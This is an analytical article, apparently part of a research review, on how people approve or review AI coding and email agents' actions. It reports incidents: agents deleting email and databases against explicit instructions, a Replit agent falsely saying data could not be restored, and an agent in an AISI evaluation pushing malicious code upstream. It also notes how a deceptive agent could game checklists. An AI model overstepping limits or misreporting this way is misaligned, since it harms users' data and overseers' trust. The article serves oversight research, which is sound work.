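*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files, from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is slang for running an agent with its permission prompts off.) Of these, 205 came from GitHub pages where users report faults to developers, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and an American database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed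 harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

The researchers read 100 reports to define categories of cause, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its labels by hand. A report could have several causes. The model's mistakes were a contributing cause in 168 reports, and the software that runs its commands and decides when to ask permission was one in 218. User review was a contributing cause in 105.

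In 80 of the 105 reports, actions ran under automatic approval, so the usual problem was that nobody reviewed them. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. Six reports had both problems. The scheme has no separate label for cases where someone saw a clear request and approved it anyway, a mistake Anthropic's paid testers made with planted commands.

Zhong and colleagues reproduce one uninformative approval request from Codex. The user had asked it to replace the word "hello" in a file one folder above the project. Codex asked permission to run a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, changed the word, and then searched the file for the old and new words. The request didn't plainly state that the script would change a file in the user's home folder, and the command that did so, `sed -i`, was in the middle of the script.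 One possible answer was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", which appears to cover later edits to other files too.

In this example the user wanted the edit, so approving it did no harm. But approving a routine-looking request such as `python3 setup.py` lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

The list of reports includes several other ways for an approval step to fail, and one success.

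| What the user reported | What happened to the approval |
| --- | --- |
| Codex showed only the first of several linked commands | The user couldn't see what they were approving |
| Claude Code repeatedly deleted configuration files, and the user approved each deletion without reading the prompt | The user failed to notice |
| Gemini's coding agent deleted documents and downloads after the user had clicked "allow always" while installing software | An earlier yes replaced the later question |
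| Gemini's coding agent was in plan mode but changed the code without proposing a plan | The agent never asked |
| GitHub Copilot suggested deleting a whole folder when the user wanted to move one file | The prompt prevented the deletion |

Few of the reports concern plan approval. Apart from the Gemini case, two users reported that Claude Code had run destructive commands or edited a source file while in plan mode. Another complained that the mode relied only on instructions to the model. Claude Code now blocks edits during planning in most sessions, so those faults may be gone. Even reading the plan perfectly would not have prevented them, because the agent acted before the person had answered.

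### "Confirm before acting"

Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta (Fortune, 2026), lost control of her email agent in February 2026. The agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, ran on a computer in her home. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and "don't action until I tell you to".

The arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier conversation with a summary to save space. Yue said her instruction was lost in the process.

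She noticed the problem quickly but couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Her messages begin at 6:00 pm by asking what it is doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end it. The agent never asked her about the deletions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident as a sign that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

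Yue's explanation is plausible, but one person's account can't establish it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested it by recreating the task in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. After compaction, they sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that asked the agent to go on but didn't authorise any deletion.

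| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
| --- | --- |
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%), which supports Yue's explanation. The agent still broke the instruction in 13 sessions where the user had just restated it (bottom row). The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the follow-up message, so these rates are probably less precise than rates from 100 independent trials.

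It is less clear how often ordinary users lose instructions this way. Across a wider set of tests by Wang and colleagues, summarising programs kept an average of 17% of the limits the researchers had inserted. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of 44 real sessions kept 81% of 269 user requirements. Wang and colleagues had mostly placed their limits in long, unrelated histories, which may have made the limits look unimportant.

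In the real sessions, however, summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, such as "ask me first", and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A user whose project is still going well after compaction therefore has little reason to suspect that the agent has lost the instruction to ask.

### A code freeze that the software didn't enforce

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools build software from written requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing should change, but the agent deleted his production database, which held live data. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin's screenshots show that the agent wrote that it had ignored a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

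Lemkin had required something close to plan approval, but only in written instructions. The agent went ahead without asking him because it already had the access it needed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is much weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a believable reason for an action without that reason having caused it. The agent was also wrong about the simpler question of whether the database could be restored. It told Lemkin that it couldn't, but in posts reproduced by LatestLY, he writes that the restoration worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

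Masad announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its restoration system, and started building a "planning-only" mode in which users could work with the agent without risking live code (Fortune, 2025). Separating the databases protects the user's live data even if the agent fails to ask for approval or the user gives it too readily. A planning-only mode does what Lemkin had tried to do with an instruction, provided that the software prevents changes while the mode is on.

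### The step that looked logical

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses, saw the harmful step in advance. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a website, which involved Terraform. Terraform creates and removes cloud servers and databases, and it keeps a state file listing what it manages. Grigorev had left his state file on an old laptop.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes two moments when he could have stopped the agent. He did stop it the first time, when he saw a long list of resources for Terraform to create even though the infrastructure already existed. He later told an interviewer for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had expected five or six resources and saw about a hundred. He was running Claude Code with its permission checks off, so Terraform had already started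 creating them by the time he cancelled the rest.

Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. While it worked, he copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked the file into the working folder, and he didn't notice that Terraform's record now described the real course platform as a result. When the agent proposed finishing the cleanup with `terraform destroy`, the plan "looked logical" to him because Terraform had created the duplicates. The command removed the whole platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

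According to Rootly's summary, Grigorev approved the command, while Grigorev says he saw it and didn't stop it. Permission checks were off, so there may have been no formal request to approve. Either way, he knew what the agent proposed and let it proceed. He teaches Terraform, so he had the knowledge to recognize the problem but failed to notice it.

An approval prompt showing only `terraform destroy` might not have saved Grigorev, because the command looked the same after the agent unpacked the file but had become disastrous to run. He caught the first problem because he saw a hundred resources where he expected a handful. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for confirmation, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. A list that included the production database would have given him a much better chance of catching the mistake.

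Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection and keeps backups that don't disappear with the database. The deletion protection and backups are probably more dependable, since he told Rootly that he is still overconfident about his Terraform skills.

### A change that people refused

In the best-documented success, a human maintainer refused harmful code that an AI agent had tried to get into a real open-source project during a computer security evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute's staff discovered the attempt on 28 July 2026, and the investigation found no resulting harm outside the test.

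The maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a student with no part in the test, who warned the project that the code was malicious. In a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026), Demir says the arguments against him made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He checked his suspicion with the Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's creator then rejected the change "for security reasons".

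People noticed the danger and had the power to stop it. But they were judging one finished piece of code, and they were better placed than most overseers. They hadn't requested the work, so they had no deadline to meet and no reason to assume it was helpful. The change also couldn't enter the project until someone accepted it, whatever the agent did next. By contrast, an employee approving their own agent's plan usually wants the task done and has often seen the agent produce dozens of good plans.

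The AISI staff running the agent had no such decision to make, because the evaluation didn't pause for their approval before the agent acted. The agent's unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring raised an alarm. Once staff knew, they ended every run within an hour. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The conditions were unusual, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters.

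### Why incidents give no failure rate

The number of published reports depends on much more than how well people review requests. If *N* is the number of requests that people answer, *b* the share that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of failures that anyone reports, then

reports = *N* × *b* × (1 − *c*) × *r*.

Suppose that people answer 10 million approval requests, of which 10,000 are bad, and that 20 reports of failure appear. If people report one failure in 100, there were 2,000 failures, and people caught 80% of the bad requests. If they report one in 500, there were 10,000 failures, and people caught none. The same 20 reports fit both cases, and in reality we don't know how many requests there are, how many are bad or what fraction of failures people report.

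Reporting is also uneven, because someone who loses a home folder is likely to complain in public, while someone who refuses a bad command usually just keeps working. The Copilot user whose prompt prevented a deletion is a rare exception. Harm that nobody notices also goes unreported. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the affected user had noticed the harm, the user had not, and those cases are public only because security researchers reported them.

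The proportions within the collection are also an unreliable guide to risk. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, and about 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. These similar figures don't show that bypassing the checks adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 products and include flaws that hurt nobody, and sessions without checks may be longer or involve different work.

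Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. Most incident reports lack such a complete count of attempts, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely this behaviour is in other conditions. The 8% also measures how often agents took such actions rather than how often maintainers refused changes, and we can't tell from one refused change how often maintainers would refuse others.

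## Experiments on redesigned approval steps

Letting people edit an agent's plan did not help them in the experiment with everyday tasks, so researchers have tried other changes. They have made people answer questions about a plan, shown more evidence in the approval window, asked for approval at a different time, and let rules or a second model make part of the decision. Only the experiment with questions had people judge plans, while the others concern single actions or work already under way.

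### Questions about the plan

A person who has to answer a question about a plan must read at least part of it. Such a question is a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason before continuing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these devices with 214 people recruited online.

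Each participant worked through five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, OpenAI's GPT-4o had written a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a planted error (an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps), and their drafts contained the same error. Participants rated how ready the work was, did what their group required, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

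| Group | What participants had to do | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions | Pick a step and say what the AI had assumed | 45 |
| What if | Pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 |
| Both | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question | 59 |
| Control | Press "Proceed" | 60 |

Ghosh and colleagues counted accepting flawed work as overreliance. The assumptions group did so least and the what-if group most. The difference had a Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For groups of this size, that means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points in the share of flawed work accepted. Neither group differed significantly from the people who only pressed "Proceed". The experiment is therefore evidence that the assumptions question works better than the what-if question, but not that either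 works better than asking nothing.

The assumptions group was significantly more likely than the control group to change its rating of the work (V = 0.12), though a changed rating can be a worse one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound work.

The statistics call for caution. The reported figures match a test that treats 285 answers as independent, although 95 people gave three answers each. Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for repeated answers, but its published estimates show the opposite result, with accuracy of 33% in the assumptions group, 52% in the control group and 58% in the what-if group. The most likely explanation is a labelling error, because the model's estimates also show higher accuracy on flawed work than on sound work, while the raw data show the reverse. If the percentages are really error rates, the assumptions question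 reduced errors from 52% to 33%, which would be a stronger result than Ghosh and colleagues claim. If the labels are right, the question lowered accuracy. The paper also gives two very different p-values for the comparison between the assumptions and control groups (0.002 and 0.33), so even the favourable reading is uncertain.

Ghosh and colleagues write that people found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference in ratings was not significant. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each question, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

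One of the interviewed participants had skimmed the draft and did not know where to start checking it. The assumptions question prompted them to return to a step in the plan, and they realised that the AI had assumed it had information that was missing from the task material. A reader can find this kind of flaw without technical knowledge.

But the participants already had a finished draft when they answered the questions, and five of the 12 interviewees had turned to the draft before the plan. Someone approving an agent's plan has no result to compare it with. For the questions, GPT-4o wrote the list of possible assumptions for each step, along with a wrong option. A deceptive agent that wrote its own list could leave out the assumption that would expose it, so a separate model or a person would have to write the list.

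### Showing what an action completes

A question about a request is of little use if the approval window leaves out the evidence needed to answer it. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, that evidence was in the history of the file the agent wanted to send. Besides the conventional approval window, they tested three windows that showed more information, with 20 volunteers using each.

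The second window added the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a complete log of the agent's steps. The fourth, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but connected them. It showed the user's instruction, followed by a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The volunteer had to decide whether that broke the instruction.

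| Approval window | Unsafe requests stopped | Sound requests stopped | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| With exact details | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| With instruction and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| Ledger | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

The catch rate rose much faster than the false rejection rate, so people were getting better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, not just rejecting more of everything. Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The benefit of arranging them is less certain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either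 the ledger or the log.

The better windows also have drawbacks. If 20 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the rates in the table still held, people using the ledger would stop 15 of the unsafe requests, compared with 9 for people using the conventional window. But they would also stop 139 sound requests instead of 82 and, at the median times, spend nearly five more hours reading. That could be worthwhile for payments but not for routine file edits. The rates would probably not hold, however, because unsafe requests would be much rarer than in the experiment.

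The volunteers also saw only accurate statements. In a real product, software would have to work out where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records every file the agent reads. Any new file the agent writes inherits the origins of everything that went into it, whether or not the agent copied the sensitive part. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. When it misses one, the ledger would show an incomplete history in the same layout as a complete one. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice false or incomplete statements.

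### A clearer record of the agent's work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues followed their study of the aquarium tickets with two tests of clearer displays, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants judged the results of finished runs, so both tests examined output review.

The first of these tests compared three kinds of summary of the agent's work: a flowchart of its actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist. The checklist showed whether the agent had met each requirement of the request and which assumptions it had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

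People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Approving a plan can lead to the same mistake, because a plan describes only the process. For example, an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then added the checklist to the full record of the agent's work and linked each requirement to the supporting text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong. The paper does not give the counts in the second and third rows below, but they follow from its averages.

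| | Old display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer wrong rejections, and people caught no more errors than before. They found errors faster (Hedges' g = −0.65, meaning a difference of 0.65 standard deviations), but the 95% interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. They were also more confident about the errors they missed (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). All of these estimates are rough because the study had 12 participants.

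The checklist may have caused the false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's record, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if the claim was false. One participant predicted that in everyday use they would check some of the requirements and still feel reassured by the list. Ticks beside the steps of a plan could have the same effect, and a deceptive agent would make sure every step got one.

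### Choosing when to ask

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) changed when the agent stops for the user to check its work, mainly to save time. If users check only at the end, an early mistake can spoil every step after it, but stopping after every step is tedious.

In a preliminary study, they watched eight people use three existing agents and saw the same sequence again and again. A person checks the result and, if it is wrong, goes back through the steps to find the first error, corrects it, and waits while the agent redoes the rest. Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a calculation. For each step where the agent could next stop, the expected time is

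time to check + *P*(no error since the last check) × time for the rest + the sum, over each step *m*, of *P*(first error at *m*) × (time to find the error, correct it and redo the work + time for the rest).

The program starts from the last step and works backwards, choosing the stopping point with the lowest expected time at each stage.

Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. With the calculated stops, they finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. They took about 29% less time when the error came early, but 4.5% more when it came late, because of the extra stops. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the calculated stops.

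The main results cover time and preference, not the share of errors people overlooked. The calculation assumes that anyone who checks faulty work notices the fault. Most participants agreed that the extra stops reduced errors, but this was only their impression. Errors were also very common, occurring in six of each person's seven trials.

Because the calculation counts only time, it gives better agents fewer stops. Zhou and colleagues assumed that each step succeeded 87.5% to 93% of the time, depending on the task, so only about a third of runs would be error-free. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, all 16 steps of the cooking task would succeed in 98% of runs, and there would be little reason to stop before the end. Checking only at the end is sensible for a shopping list but not for a payment, because redoing the step doesn't bring the money back. Zhou and colleagues propose including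 factors other than time and making checks mandatory before high-stakes actions, but they didn't test either change.

### Rules set in advance

People could also avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the user's requests and seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

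One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Set their own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
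| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when people were asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The first group also stopped about 6% of the necessary actions. This false rejection rate, combined with a catch rate of 60%, is one of the better human results for action approval. The conditions were favourable, as the descriptions were in plain language and the session lasted only about 11 minutes.

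After adjustment, the people who set their own rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The rules did little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those. Of the other 46, the rules automatically blocked 31 and allowed 15. A "never" rule on private information would have stopped every attempt to read it without blocking any necessary action, but only ten of the 35 people chose one.

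Yan did not collect people's reasons, so it isn't clear why the third group said yes so often. They saw the same descriptions as everyone else, but perhaps having set some rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. Some approvals were probably not mistakes, since a user may be glad of an offer they had not thought of. All 31 people in this group who were asked whether the assistant should call the airport to confirm the flight said yes. But preference can't explain every approval. Before the simulated day began, participants had said how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone in the third group answered "never" to an overreach action but then set the rule to "ask", and in 24 of those cases they approved the action.

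Yan first assigned people to groups at random but then recruited more people for the rules group alone, to bring it closer in size to the others, so the comparison was not fully random. The extra recruits did not create the gap, because the rules group in the original random sample also stopped 25 points less overreach than the group that approved everything. But that sample had only 16 people in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others, which would be very unlikely if everyone had an equal chance of joining each group. More people may have abandoned the version with rules before finishing, in which case those who stayed were not typical.

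Even a firm rule works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and decides, for example, whether a tool can delete something. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the software sent uncertain cases to the user, the misses fell to 11% but unnecessary prompts rose to 7%. In the experiment with people, Yan fixed the categories in advance instead of using the classifier.

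People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, though the third group let through about 60% of the actions that nobody had requested.

### Letting a model review first

The research on browser warnings suggests that people might take prompts more seriously if a model removed the routine ones. Yan tested something close to this with the second group. The model referred all seven overreach actions and only three necessary ones, so seven of the ten prompts concerned something the user had not asked for. People still approved 46% of the overreach actions, and stopped no more of them than the people who answered all 18 prompts.

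Unlike browser warnings, which tell the user what is wrong, Yan's prompts described the action in neutral terms and did not recommend an answer. A prompt that explained why the model had referred the action to the user might have worked better.

What happens after the model flags an action can matter more than how well it detects problems. If it flags a share *q* of the bad actions and people stop a share *c* of those they see, the system stops

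*q* × *c*

of the bad actions when people decide, and *q* when the software blocks everything the model flags. In Yan's experiment, *q* was 100% and *c* was 54%. Automatic blocking would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, a false rejection rate of 27%.

Hossain and colleagues tried automatic blocking with their monitor. In 240 runs that contained an attack, two small open-weight models carried out forbidden actions in 110 runs without the block and in 13 with it. The block also reduced the number of harmless runs the agents completed, from 214 of 240 to 206. These results depended on a complete record of the agent's actions. With part of the record missing, one agent's monitor caught 51 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, down from 69, and that agent completed only 77% of its harmless tasks because the software blocked whatever the monitor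 could not settle.

Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent, added to Google's coding agent Jules, that criticises and improves a whole plan before Jules runs any code. The critic reviews only plans that go ahead without a person's approval, so its results should be compared with having no review at all. Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failures but not how it measured them or how often Jules failed before. If the reduction is relative and 20 tasks in 100 used to fail, about 18 would fail now. Fewer failures would help developers, but a plan can complete its task and still do something the user would have forbidden. The announcement does not include the share of harmful or deceptive plans that the critic catches.

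Anthropic's action classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that paid testers saw. AmPermBench, an independent stress test of the same product, was less favourable. According to Yan, it found that automated permission systems missed some overreach when prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

Both results can be right because they measure different skills. A reviewer can recognise a plainly dangerous command without knowing much about what the user wants, but an ambiguous request requires it to judge how far the user's permission extends. Anthropic found in its own analysis that its classifier's mistakes were usually in making this judgement, so the 89% figure is a poor measure of how well the classifier handles vague instructions.

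*Ajar* (2026), another independent evaluation, also suggests that auto mode's decisions depend heavily on the user's request. Researchers told the agent to propose particular actions and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. They first put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. When they moved the same instruction into the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they presented. Deferring to the user respects their wishes, but someone who pastes in instructions from a website may authorise actions they have not thought about.

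An automatic reviewer might do better if it could see what a command changes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test system for coding agents that undoes any command the reviewer blocks and tells the agent why. In principle, the reviewer can then judge the effects of a command instead of guessing them from its text. This works for files on a test computer, but nobody can take back a sent email in the same way.

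### Who controls the reviewer?

When a model selects which requests reach a person, that person no longer controls each action but may still have meaningful control of the system as a whole, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. For an automatic reviewer, this depends partly on whether people can find out what it allowed, change its limits and turn it off.

Current products give people only some of these powers. When Michael and Roesner tried Codex, its automatic review was off by default, and users could switch it on or off at any time, but only for all tools at once. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old ones still had it when reopened.

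Research prototypes have different gaps. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Many of the proposals reduced the effort of setting permissions, stated the rules in a formal language, or enforced them with ordinary software that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement, but none fully achieved all three.

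Small product details can also determine who is in charge. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code ignores a shared project's setting for auto mode and uses its built-in default instead, even if the developer has saved a different default. The built-in default is now also auto mode. If the handbook is right, a developer who prefers Manual mode could open such a project and have the automatic reviewer make the decisions, unless they had named a mode when starting the program.

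Hossain and colleagues suggest, alternatively, that the software should block clear violations and prompt a person only when its evidence is incomplete, stating what is missing. The user would then receive few prompts, each with a reason, but these would be the cases the software could not decide, much as Bainbridge's factory operators were left with whatever the engineers could not automate. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested how well people judge those cases.
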